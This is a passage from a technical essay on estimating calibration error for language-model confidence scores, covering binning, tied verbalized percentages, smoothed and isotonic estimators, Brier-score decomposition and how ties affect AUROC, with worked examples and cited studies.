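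The counts in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) show how much a few answers can affect calibration error. Sánchez asked models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the models received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to find these among irrelevant ones. The table shows the second condition's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The gaps and contributions are calculated from his figures, with each region treated as one bin.

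| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60–79 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.00 | +0.75 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80–89 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.33 | +0.53 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 118 | 0.98 | 0.81 | +0.17 | 0.163 |
| Fable 5 | 0–59 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.17 | +0.26 | 0.013 |
| Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.28 | 0.012 |
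| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.65 | +0.20 | 0.044 |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 0.94 | 0.89 | +0.05 | 0.032 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's MCE of 0.75 comes from only two answers, both wrong. If the model's true accuracy at that confidence were 75%, two independent answers would both be wrong one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence of miscalibration. When GPT-5.6 Sol received only the relevant documents, all 123 of its answers were in the top region, and its MCE and ECE were both 0.156. Adding the irrelevant documents raised the ECE to 0.188 and the MCE to 0.75.

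Fable 5's two largest gaps are equally unreliable, because chance could easily have produced either one or reversed its sign. If the true accuracy were 42.5%, at most one of six answers would be correct about 20% of the time. If it were 72%, five out of five answers would be correct about 19% of the time. These calculations understate the role of chance because they treat repeated runs of the same question as independent. With only the relevant documents, Fable 5 has an MCE of 0.60 because of a single correct answer at 40% confidence, although its ECE over the four regions is about 0.05.

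Fable 5 is also an exception to the rule that most calibration error comes from the highest scores. Its 26 answers scored between 80 and 89 contribute more error than its 81 answers scored 90 or above. The gap of 0.20 in the 80–89 range is less likely to be chance, particularly because Fable 5 was overconfident by 0.21 in the same range when it had only the relevant documents.

All of Sánchez's gaps depend on his automatic grader, which marked some correct answers as wrong because they used an unexpected form, such as a different date format. Across all six models, with the irrelevant documents included, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. This fell to about 50% after a provisional correction of the grading. The grading errors were therefore concentrated at high confidence, as one would expect when a confident model is right. They probably explain some of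 GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 0.17 at the top of the range, although Sánchez found that many confident wrong answers remained under every scoring he tried.

### The same answers in different regions

When scores are continuous, the low end of the range can contain many answers. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested the released version of Laya and found 1,767 distinct scores with a mean of 0.553, while the model's accuracy was 0.767. The model was underconfident in every bin that contained answers, by between 0.065 and 0.275. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* found slight net overconfidence for the same model. A known defect in the released version's temperature setting, which rescales all its scores, may explain the difference, but neither result describes the model in every configuration.

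When a model gives both token scores and verbalized confidence, the two signals may place different answers in the top region of their diagrams, so a comparison of their errors from 0.9 to 1.0 may not cover the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that mean verbalized confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the mean token score for the same answers. The largest errors occurred when accuracy was low and the model spread its probability over many possible first tokens but stated high confidence. Many of these answers would appear towards the left of the token-score diagram and at the far right of the verbalized one.

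Low verbalized scores can still identify likely errors when a model uses them. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), only 7.1% of a baseline model's answers with a stated confidence below 0.3 were correct, compared with 10.0% after calibration. The main change after calibration was that high confidence became a much better sign of a correct answer, as the difference in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers grew from 0.165 to 0.681.

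### Acting above a threshold

Many uses of confidence scores involve a cut-off. A company might accept a model's answer if the stated confidence is at least 90% and pass the question to a person otherwise. For the accepted answers, only the calibration error at confidences of 90% or more matters, so the ECE of the whole test set can be misleading.

Suppose two models each state 0.60 confidence for half of their answers and 0.95 for the other half. The first is right 60% of the time at 0.60 and 75% at 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time at 0.60 and 95% at 0.95. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but if a company accepted only answers at 0.90 or above, 25% of the answers it accepted from the first model would be wrong, compared with 5% from the second.

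Sánchez's counts allow the same calculation for real models. With irrelevant documents included, accepting only answers with a stated confidence of 90 or above would exclude 5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers and raise its accuracy from 79% to 81%. For Fable 5, it would exclude 37 of the 118 answers with a stated confidence and raise accuracy from 81% to 89%. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence of 98% implies about 2 errors among its accepted answers, but the grader counted 22.

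Arkoudas and Batzoglou illustrate this kind of error with a bet. A user who believes a stated confidence of 95% should be willing to risk $19 to win $1 on the answer being correct. If the true accuracy is 70%, the user loses $5 per bet on average.

When a model expresses confidence in words, the corresponding measure is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. These error rates can't be converted into calibration gaps, because a phrase such as "I'm certain" has no exact probability. They do measure the risk to a user who relies on such phrases.

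The direction of the error also matters. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* points out that a uniformly underconfident model sends too many questions to a person, which is costly, while an overconfident model lets wrong answers through.

The region an evaluator reports should also start at the cut-off. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* argues that a cut-off of 0.9 would not avoid Laya's overconfidence, because the model is overconfident by 0.23 between 0.8 and 1.0. That is plausible, but this bin includes answers on both sides of the cut-off, and the overconfidence could be much larger below 0.9 than above it. To check, the evaluator would have to calculate accuracy and mean confidence for only the answers at 0.9 and above.

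## Diagrams and estimators that handle repeated values

When a model states only a few confidence values, an evaluator can measure its accuracy at each value without bins. This doesn't work for token scores, because nearly every score is different. A verbalized score and a token score can therefore have the same ECE without being equally well calibrated. Isotonic regression, kernel smoothing and cumulative differences all avoid fixed bins, but they handle ties differently and each can hide some errors. The choice between them matters most when a model's calibration error is small.

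### Why the error of coarse scores is easier to measure

Suppose a model states 0.90 confidence for 30% of its answers. A test of 1,000 questions gives about 300 answers at that value and a test of 10,000 gives about 3,000, so the measured accuracy at 0.90 gets closer to the true accuracy as the test grows. The same happens at every value the model uses, so per-value ECE approaches the model's true calibration error.

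With continuous scores, a larger test mostly adds new scores with one answer each, rather than more answers at existing scores. The evaluator therefore has to combine answers with different scores, which works only if accuracy changes smoothly with the score. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) argues that nobody can verify this assumption in practice, and that without it the calibration error of a continuous score is impossible to estimate.

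Fixed bins average over any differences inside them. With unlimited data, the binned error can be lower than the true error but never higher, for the same reason that merging groups can't raise ECE. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any set of bins, a model can have a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In their example, the model is underconfident on half of each bin and overconfident on the other half, so the errors cancel.

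They found a milder version in a real image classifier, VGG16, after recalibrating its scores with a standard method. On 25,000 ImageNet images, 15 bins gave a root-mean-square calibration error of about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

In an invented comparison of two signals, a model states 0.85 for every answer and is right 80% of the time, so its verbalized confidence has an ECE of exactly 0.05. Its token scores for the same answers are spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90. Answers with token scores below 0.85 are right 65% of the time, and those above are right 95% of the time. Ten equal-width bins put all the token scores in one bin, with a mean of 0.85 and an accuracy of 80%, so their binned ECE is also 0.05. But the scores are too high by 0.175 on average in the lower half and too low by 0.075 in the upper half, so their true calibration error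 is 0.125.

Twenty bins would show the difference in this example because one bin edge is at 0.85. No fixed number of bins is fine enough for every continuous score, but a coarse score never needs more than one group for each distinct value.

Estimating an accuracy curve also takes less data when scores are coarse. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite results showing that, with their method, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for discrete scores but only to 1/∛n for continuous ones, where n is the number of answers. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers with discrete scores and eight times as many with continuous scores.

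Some developers make scores coarse so that evaluators can measure their calibration error. Kumar and colleagues propose a correction that fits a smooth function to a model's scores, then replaces each result with the average of its bin, so the corrected scores take a limited number of values. If a system rounds its token scores this way before using them, an evaluator can compare their per-value ECE directly with that of verbalized confidence.

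### How small groups inflate the error

Sampling noise pushes the measured error in the opposite direction, because ECE counts every chance miss as a positive error. If a perfectly calibrated model states the value v in n_v answers, the average size of the miss is about

√(2/π) × √(v(1 − v) / n_v) ≈ 0.8 × √(v(1 − v) / n_v).

The second square root is the standard error of the accuracy, and √(2/π) is the average absolute size of a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Weighting each value by its share of the n answers gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have on average:

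expected ECE ≈ (0.8 / n) × Σ √(n_v × v(1 − v))

Noise alone would give the model with four stated confidence values, from the discussion of bin boundaries, an ECE of about 0.012 over its 1,000 answers even if it were perfectly calibrated. With only 100 answers in the same proportions, the ECE would be about 0.037. Expected ECE also rises with the number of groups. If 1,000 answers with confidences around 0.9 fell evenly into 15 groups, it would be about 0.029.

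Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of binned ECE by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers and used these curves as simulated models whose true calibration error was known. They then drew test sets from the simulated models and compared the measured error with the true error. Binned ECE could be too high or too low, and the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. The best number of bins grew with the size of the test set.

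The simulations also suggest roughly how many answers an evaluator needs. With fewer than 500, an evaluator could reliably detect miscalibration only if it was greater than 10%, and detecting 2% took more than 10,000. The simulated scores were spread evenly over the scale. A model that mostly reports four values should need fewer answers, because more answers share each value.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal-mass bins over equual-width ones. That is good advice for the continuous, heavily skewed scores they studied, but equal-mass bins can put answers with the same confidence in different bins. Their estimator has the same problem, since it starts with one equal-mass bin and adds bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. If a model states 0.90 for every answer, any difference in accuracy between two bins depends only on the order of the answers in the file. The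 procedure stops at one bin if the second bin has lower accuracy, which is about as likely as not, and otherwise continues.

A correction from meteorology suits coarse scores better. Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker proposed it in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues state it for a model with a finite set of values:

squared error = Σ (n_v / n) × [(v − a_v)² − a_v(1 − a_v) / (n_v − 1)]

Here a_v is the measured accuracy at the value v. The second term in the brackets estimates the amount that noise adds to the squared gap. If 34 of 40 answers at 0.90 are correct, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0033, so the value contributes slightly less than zero and there is no sign of miscalibration. If 3,400 of 4,000 are correct, the correction is 0.00003 and almost all of the squared gap remains.

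The formula is undefined for a value that occurs only once, because n_v − 1 is then zero, so the evaluator must leave such values out or merge them with others. Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the number of answers an evaluator needs, but their proof assumes that every value is reasonably common. Verbalized confidence rarely meets that condition, because most models use a few values very often and others hardly ever.

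### One point for each value

The simplest reliability diagram for coarse scores is the one Winkler and Murphy drew for rain forecasts, with one point per stated value. Adding a count and an interval to each point shows how far to trust it. For the model with four values, the points are:

| Stated value | Answers | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
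| 0.90 | 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 85% | 81% to 88% |
| 1.00 | 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions that works for small groups and for accuracies near 100%. None of the four intervals contains its stated value, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps. The per-value ECE of 0.10 is far above the 0.012 that noise alone would produce.

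Intervals help readers avoid overinterpreting confidence values that a model rarely states. Llama 2 Chat 70B stated 0.9 for only two CommonsenseQA questions. If both answers were correct, the point would be at 100% accuracy, but its interval would run from 34% to 100%, which is too wide to be evidence of underconfidence. The intervals will be too narrow if the evaluator asks each question several times and counts every reply, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

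### Pooling values that are out of order

Accuracy should normally rise with confidence, and Dimitriadis and colleagues use this expectation to group confidence values automatically. They use isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the outcomes without ever falling. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve by merging neighbouring confidence values whenever the higher value has the lower accuracy.

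For the four-value model, it works as follows:

1. The accuracies at 0.85 and 0.90 are 95% and 80%, which is the wrong order. Together, the two values have 430 correct answers out of 500, or 86%.
2. The next value, 0.95, has an accuracy of 85%, which is lower than 86%. Merging it with the other two gives 770 correct answers out of 900, or 85.6%.
3. At 1.00, the accuracy is 90%, which is higher than 85.6%, so this value stays separate.

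The resulting diagram has points at 85.6% for the first three values and at 90% for 1.00. The average distance between the stated values and this curve is 0.062, compared with a per-value ECE of 0.10.

The isotonic method starts by grouping answers with the same score, so their order in the file has no effect. It also doesn't require the evaluator to choose bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues use 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, to show why avoiding that choice helps. For one forecasting method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different, and the 10-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 0.25. The isotonic method gives a single diagram without the spike.

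Their software draws separate dots for discrete scores and horizontal segments for continuous ones. It treats scores as discrete if all distinct values are at least 0.01 apart. Whole percentages meet this condition, but one reply of 95.5% among many of 95% would switch the entire diagram to the continuous style.

The method works well when accuracy is lower at higher stated confidence just by chance. In Sánchez's test with irrelevant documents, Fable 5 was right on all 5 answers with a stated confidence from 60 to 79, but on only 17 of the 26 answers from 80 to 89. Pooling the two groups gives an accuracy of 71%, which is more believable than 100% based on five answers.

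Pooling works badly when accuracy really does fall as stated confidence rises. The four-value model is clearly underconfident at 0.85, where the interval for its accuracy starts at 91%, yet the pooled curve puts its accuracy there at 85.6%, which looks almost perfectly calibrated. Roelofs and colleagues defend the assumption that accuracy rises with confidence for classifiers trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct label. Their defence is weaker for verbalized confidence, because a stated percentage is generated text and ordinary language model training doesn't directly reward percentages that match accuracy. An evaluator can check for this problem by plotting the unpooled points, with their intervals, on the same diagram.

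Dimitriadis and colleagues add two kinds of uncertainty band. Consistency bands lie around the diagonal and show how far the curve of a perfectly calibrated model would stray by chance. Confidence bands lie around the measured curve and show where the true curve might be. Either can help a reader, but the caption should specify which one the diagram uses.

### Why a tiny change in scores can change ECE

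Exact ECE has an odd property that matters for tied scores. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) illustrates it with a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to an event that happens half the time. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to every event and half of the events happen, so its ECE is 0. Now suppose its probability falls to 0.499 whenever the event will not happen and rises to 0.501 whenever it will. The gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency is then 0.499 in both groups, so the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499 even though each probability changed by only 0.001. The ECE gets closer to 0.5 as the shift approaches zero, which makes it a discontinuous function of the predicted probabilities.

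Per-value ECE jumps only when a small change in the scores breaks a tie. If all the scores in a finite test set are different, a small enough change leaves every answer in its own group, and the ECE changes only slightly. But a small change can separate right answers from wrong ones when many answers share a score. Verbalized confidence has large ties, so a switch from 90% to a mixture of 89% and 91% could change its ECE a lot, but only if the new values tracked correctness. Shifts unrelated to correctness leave each group's accuracy about the same and hardly affect the true error.

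Binning doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates scores of 0.499 and 0.501 and gives an ECE of 0.499. Fifteen equal-width bins put both scores in the same bin and give an ECE of 0.

The high figure is correct by the definition of calibration, because answers that are always right but have a probability of 0.501 are severely underconfident. But the difference between 0.500 and 0.501 is negligible for a user. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* therefore measures how far a predictor is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. In the example, that distance is at most 0.001, since changing every score back to 0.5 restores perfect calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this distance can't change by more than the average change in the scores.

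### Smoothing over neighbouring scores

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the discontinuity by averaging over nearby scores before they compute the error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that their method smooths the difference between outcome and confidence, not the outcome alone. For a fixed amount of smoothing, the error is

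smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, c_i) × (y_i − c_i)| dt,

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and K is a bell-shaped weight that is largest when the point t on the scale is close to c_i. The width of the bell is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the predictor that alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 has a smooth ECE of about 0.008 instead of 0.499.

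Smoothing treats tied answers identically and has no bin edges for 0.90 to fall on. However, it mixes neighbouring values, so opposite errors can cancel as they do in a bin. For the four-value model, a bandwidth of 0.01 gives an error of 0.099, close to the per-value ECE, because the values are five bandwidths apart, so smoothing barely mixes them. A bandwidth of 0.05 gives 0.069, because much of the underconfidence at 0.85 cancels against the overconfidence at 0.90. An evaluator who reports smooth ECE for round percentages should therefore state the bandwidth.

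Researchers already use smoothed diagrams for language models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues publish them next to ten-bin ECE to avoid the jumps at bin edges. The diagrams in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) have a fixed bandwidth of 0.05, which is wide enough to blend 90% with 95%. For coarse scores, it helps that their curve gets thicker where the model gave more answers, and that histograms below it show the confidences of right and wrong answers separately. Without such cues, a smoothed curve can look just as solid at confidence levels where the model gave no answers.

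A related method treats a coarse expression of confidence as covering a range. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, represent each phrase by a probability distribution, so "maybe" could be a broad curve centred on 0.5. Each answer then contributes to several bins, in proportion to the share of its curve in each. Because answers are spread across bin edges, the result depends much less on the number of bins.

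The same idea could apply to a stated 90% that means roughly 90%, but the width is difficult to choose. Wang and colleagues took theirs from a survey of how radiologists understand diagnostic phrases, and a language model may not use a phrase or number the same way. They also had to treat complete certainty separately, because it is a single point with no spread, and they report a second ECE that leaves out those answers. This second ECE would ignore most answers from a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stated 100 in more than two thirds of its reports to Dai and Wang.

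### Adding up the differences

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, measure calibration without bins or bandwidths. Their measure is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest distance between their running totals. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus outcome, and divides the largest absolute total by the number of answers.

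The running totals for the four-value model are −20, +10, +50 and +60 after each value. The largest is the final total, 60, so the error is 0.06, which equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Underconfidence at the lowest value cancels against overconfidence at higher values, so cancellation can occur across the whole scale, not just between neighbouring values. But if a model giving 1,000 answers were underconfident by 30 answers in the lower half of the scale and overconfident by 30 in the upper half, the measure would still be 0.03, while the difference between mean confidence and accuracy would be 0.

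If an estimator keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness and checks it after every answer, the result depends on the order of answers with the same score. Suppose a model states 0.90 for 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. If the 100 wrong answers come first, the total rises to 90 before returning to 0, so the measured error is 90/1,000 = 0.09 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Checking the total only after the last answer at each confidence value gives the correct result of 0.

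### A confidence interval on 100 questions

Without a confidence interval, an ECE estimate can make ordinary sampling noise look like miscalibration. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, derive an interval for the squared ℓ2 ECE after correcting for bias. If the interval includes zero, there is no significant evidence that the model is miscalibrated. They found that bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test set to estimate uncertainty, produces intervals that miss the true error too often, especially for models with small calibration errors.

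They applied the method to the verbalized confidence of four models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU:

| Model | ECE with 20 bins | Significantly miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 37.26% | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 13.92% | No |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.02% | No |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.20% | No |

The result for Qwen3 14B is unsurprising. By the noise formula, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.07 if 100 answers were split evenly among five confidence values around 0.8.

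Llama 3's result is less convincing. With 100 answers, the standard error of the difference between mean confidence and accuracy is at most 0.05 for a calibrated model. If Llama 3's calibration errors were all in the same direction, that difference would be 0.139, or nearly three standard errors, and a simple test of overall overconfidence would have detected it. A test for any pattern of errors across 20 bins has less power to detect this one. A non-significant result on 100 questions doesn't establish that a model is well calibrated.

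Verbalized confidence also fits the theory poorly. Sun and colleagues explain that they use bins because exact ties are rare, but ties are common in stated percentages. They acknowledge other differences from ordinary classifiers, such as the lack of a probability for each option, but don't mention ties when describing the experiment. It is unclear whether the intervals are as reliable for coarse scores as for the continuous scores in their simulations.

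For coarse scores, an evaluator can run a simpler test by simulation: treat every stated value as the true chance of a correct answer, draw random outcomes, and recompute per-value ECE several thousand times. If very few simulated ECEs are as large as the measured one, chance is a poor explanation for the measured error. The test works with any number of ties and needs no bins, but a single wrong answer at a stated confidence of 1.00 is enough to fail it.

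### How much the choice of estimator matters

The methods give noticeably different results for the four-value model, although the answers and stated confidences are identical:

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| One group per value | 0.100 |
| Ten equal-width bins | 0.06 or 0.10, depending on the edge rule |
| Distance to the isotonic curve | 0.062 |
| Smooth ECE, bandwidth 0.01 | 0.099 |
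| Smooth ECE, bandwidth 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Largest cumulative difference | 0.060 |

Kim and Kang found much smaller effects in real data. The table shows how much the difference in ECE between verbalized confidence and token scores changed across their 20 combinations of model and question set, with token scores computed after the bare question or after the confidence prompt:

| Replacement for ten-bin ECE | Bare question, mean (largest) | Confidence prompt, mean (largest) |
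|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 0.005 (0.012) | 0.004 (0.014) |
| Cumulative difference | 0.015 (0.092) | 0.009 (0.026) |
| Smoothed ECE | 0.027 (0.049) | 0.010 (0.027) |

The choice of estimator changed which signal looked better in only 1 of these 120 comparisons, which was for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA with smoothed ECE and the confidence prompt. Kim and Kang used simplified versions of the kernel methods, so the table isn't an exact test of the published estimators, but large differences would probably still have appeared.

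*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) reports initial experiments on image classifiers in which binned ECE closely followed a smoothed version that has no discontinuities.

In absolute terms, these effects are similar to those for single models, although the results seem to conflict. Dai and Wang could double GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.051 to 0.102 by changing the bins, but that increase is about the same as Kim and Kang's largest change for smoothed ECE and smaller than their largest for the cumulative difference. The doubling looks large because GPT-5.2's error was small to begin with. In Kim and Kang's tests, the two signals differed by 0.304 on average after the bare question, so a shift of 0.027 rarely changed which one scored better.

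The verbalized scores in Kim and Kang's study were also so overconfident that little error could cancel. The average shift across 20 combinations is smaller than the worst one. Any change that affects both signals equally leaves the difference between them the same. Kim and Kang's list of estimators also omits equal-mass bins, which gave the lowest figure for GPT-5.2.

The choice of estimator matters more when the candidates have similar calibration errors. Roelofs and colleagues used calibration error to choose among three ways of correcting each of ten image classifiers. Ordinary binned ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and their own estimator did so for seven.

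With coarse scores, an evaluator can check in advance whether the choice of estimator could matter. Binned ECE is at least the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and at most the per-value ECE. The same limits apply to smooth ECE with a fixed bandwidth and to the cumulative difference with ties kept together. If the limits are 0.42 and 0.43, any of these methods will do. For the four-value model they are 0.06 and 0.10, so a rival with an ECE of 0.08 could look better or worse depending on the method.

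## What calibration error leaves out when many answers share a score

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as with the earlier model whose confidence is always 0.7. AUROC and the Brier score do reflect how well scores make this distinction. However, ties also affect both measures, and for some related measures, the ranking of methods can depend on how the evaluator connects the points on a curve.

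### Two calibrated models

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer. The second assigns 0.60 to 500 answers, 300 of which are correct, and 1.00 to the other 500, all of which are correct.

| | Always states 0.80 | States 0.60 or 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 |

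A user who wanted to find all 200 errors would have to check 500 answers from the second model but all 1,000 from the first. Both models still have an ECE of zero with any bins that keep tied answers together, because each model's accuracy equals its confidence at every value it outputs.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the Brier score has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that each answer is correct.

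### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The meteorologist Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), separated the Brier score into a part for calibration, a part for information and a part for the difficulty of the forecasts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

For a model whose answers have an overall accuracy of a, and an accuracy of a_v at each stated value v, the parts are:

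- reliability = Σ (n_v / n) × (v − a_v)²
- resolution = Σ (n_v / n) × (a_v − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between stated confidence values. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

The formula follows from the mean squared error of the answers that share a confidence value v. If a fraction a_v of them are correct, that error is a_v(1 − v)² + (1 − a_v)v², which equals (v − a_v)² + a_v(1 − a_v). Averaged over all answers, the first term is the reliability and the second is the uncertainty minus the resolution.

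The table applies this to the two calibrated models and to the earlier model with four stated values. That earlier model was right 95% of the time at a stated confidence of 0.85, 80% at 0.90, 85% at 0.95 and 90% at 1.00.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| States 0.60 or 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
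| Four stated values | 0.0100 | 0.0029 | 0.1204 | 0.1275 |

The four-value model would have had a better Brier score, 0.1204, if it had stated its overall accuracy of 0.86 every time. Its scores contain some information, but their miscalibration raises the Brier score by more than that information lowers it. Its AUROC is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because it gives its lowest confidence to its most accurate answers. If an evaluator replaced each stated value with the accuracy at that value, the Brier score would fall to 0.1175 and the AUROC would rise to 0.62.

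The three parts add up exactly to the Brier score only if every group contains a single stated value. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that bins of differing scores require two more terms, plus the variance of the scores within each bin and minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. These terms can be large. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, the Brier score was 0.19, but the three parts came to 0.25 with all forecasts in one bin.

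With verbalized confidence, an evaluator can avoid the within-bin variance and covariance terms by grouping answers by stated value. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins instead, and its three-part decomposition differs from the Brier score of verbalized confidence by 0.003 to 0.006. The paper attributes this difference to the variance of scores within bins. But that variance can be at most 0.0025 in a bin of width 0.1, so if each bin's confidence is the mean of its scores, some of the difference must come from the covariance term, which means that accuracy differed between stated values in the same bin. Verbalized confidence had low resolution and a large reliability error in both model families tested.

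Small samples inflate measured resolution because it includes chance differences in accuracy between groups. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition therefore overstates how good a score a forecaster could reach by recalibrating. For the four-value model, chance adds about 0.0003 to the resolution on average with 1,000 answers, but about 0.003 with 100 answers, which is as much as the true resolution. A rarely stated value adds about as much of this noise as a common one.

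*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* gives a real example of confidence signals with similar ECE but different resolution. The ECE was 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.037 for a signal from inside the model and 0.043 for a behavioural consensus score, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the consensus score had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. The pooled ECE figures cover different questions for each signal. If the resolution figures do too, the difference in questions may explain part of that gap, because resolution can't exceed uncertainty, which is largest when a model is right half the time.

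### How ties affect AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but coarseness can still change it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that no monotone rescaling can change AUROC, which is true as long as different scores remain different. Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, but it can change AUROC by making them equal.

The model that states 0.60 or 1.00 has 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, which form 160,000 correct-wrong pairs. In 100,000 of them, the correct answer has a score of 1.00 and the wrong one 0.60. In the other 60,000, both have 0.60, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 130,000 / 160,000 ≈ 0.81. It would be 0.63 if each tie counted as 0 and 1.00 if each counted as 1.

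Papers don't always make clear how AUROC treats ties. The formula in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense counts only pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. Taken literally, it gives a model that always states the same confidence an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. Jiménez‐Valverde (2025), in *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, explains that the usual calculation, which joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, matches the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts a tie as half. He adds that when there are ties, AUROC is no longer simply the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one.

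The fewer values a model states, the more its AUROC depends on this rule. Muschelli (2019) points out in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that a score with k distinct values has only k − 1 thresholds between them, and he calls AUROC potentially misleading when there is only one threshold. The AUROC of a two-value score is the average of the share of correct answers that received the higher value (62.5% in the example) and the share of wrong answers that received the lower one (100%).

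To see how much rounding can cost, suppose that a model's true chance of being right is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 over a very large test set. One score equals that chance exactly. The others divide the range into equal parts and replace every score with the average of its part:

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance | 0 | 0.722 | 0.0208 | 0.1667 |
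| Five values | 0 | 0.713 | 0.0200 | 0.1675 |
| Two values | 0 | 0.667 | 0.0156 | 0.1719 |
| One value | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.1875 |

All four scores are perfectly calibrated. Five well-placed values preserve 96% of the resolution and nearly all of the AUROC, so using only a few values does little harm in itself. The loss becomes serious when most answers share one or two values, as they did for the six models that Dai and Wang tested.

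AUROC also depends on how widely the true chance of a correct answer varies across questions. A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.72 here. This makes AUROCs from different question sets hard to compare.

### Missing thresholds

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) measured the practical cost of ties in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They mainly tested Qwen3-32B, on four classification tasks:

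| Dataset | Task | Examples | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 872 | 2 |
| SST-5 | Sentiment of film reviews | 2,210 | 5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Topic of a question | 6,000 | 10 |
| Amazon ESCI | Relevance of a product to a search | 8,604 | 4 |

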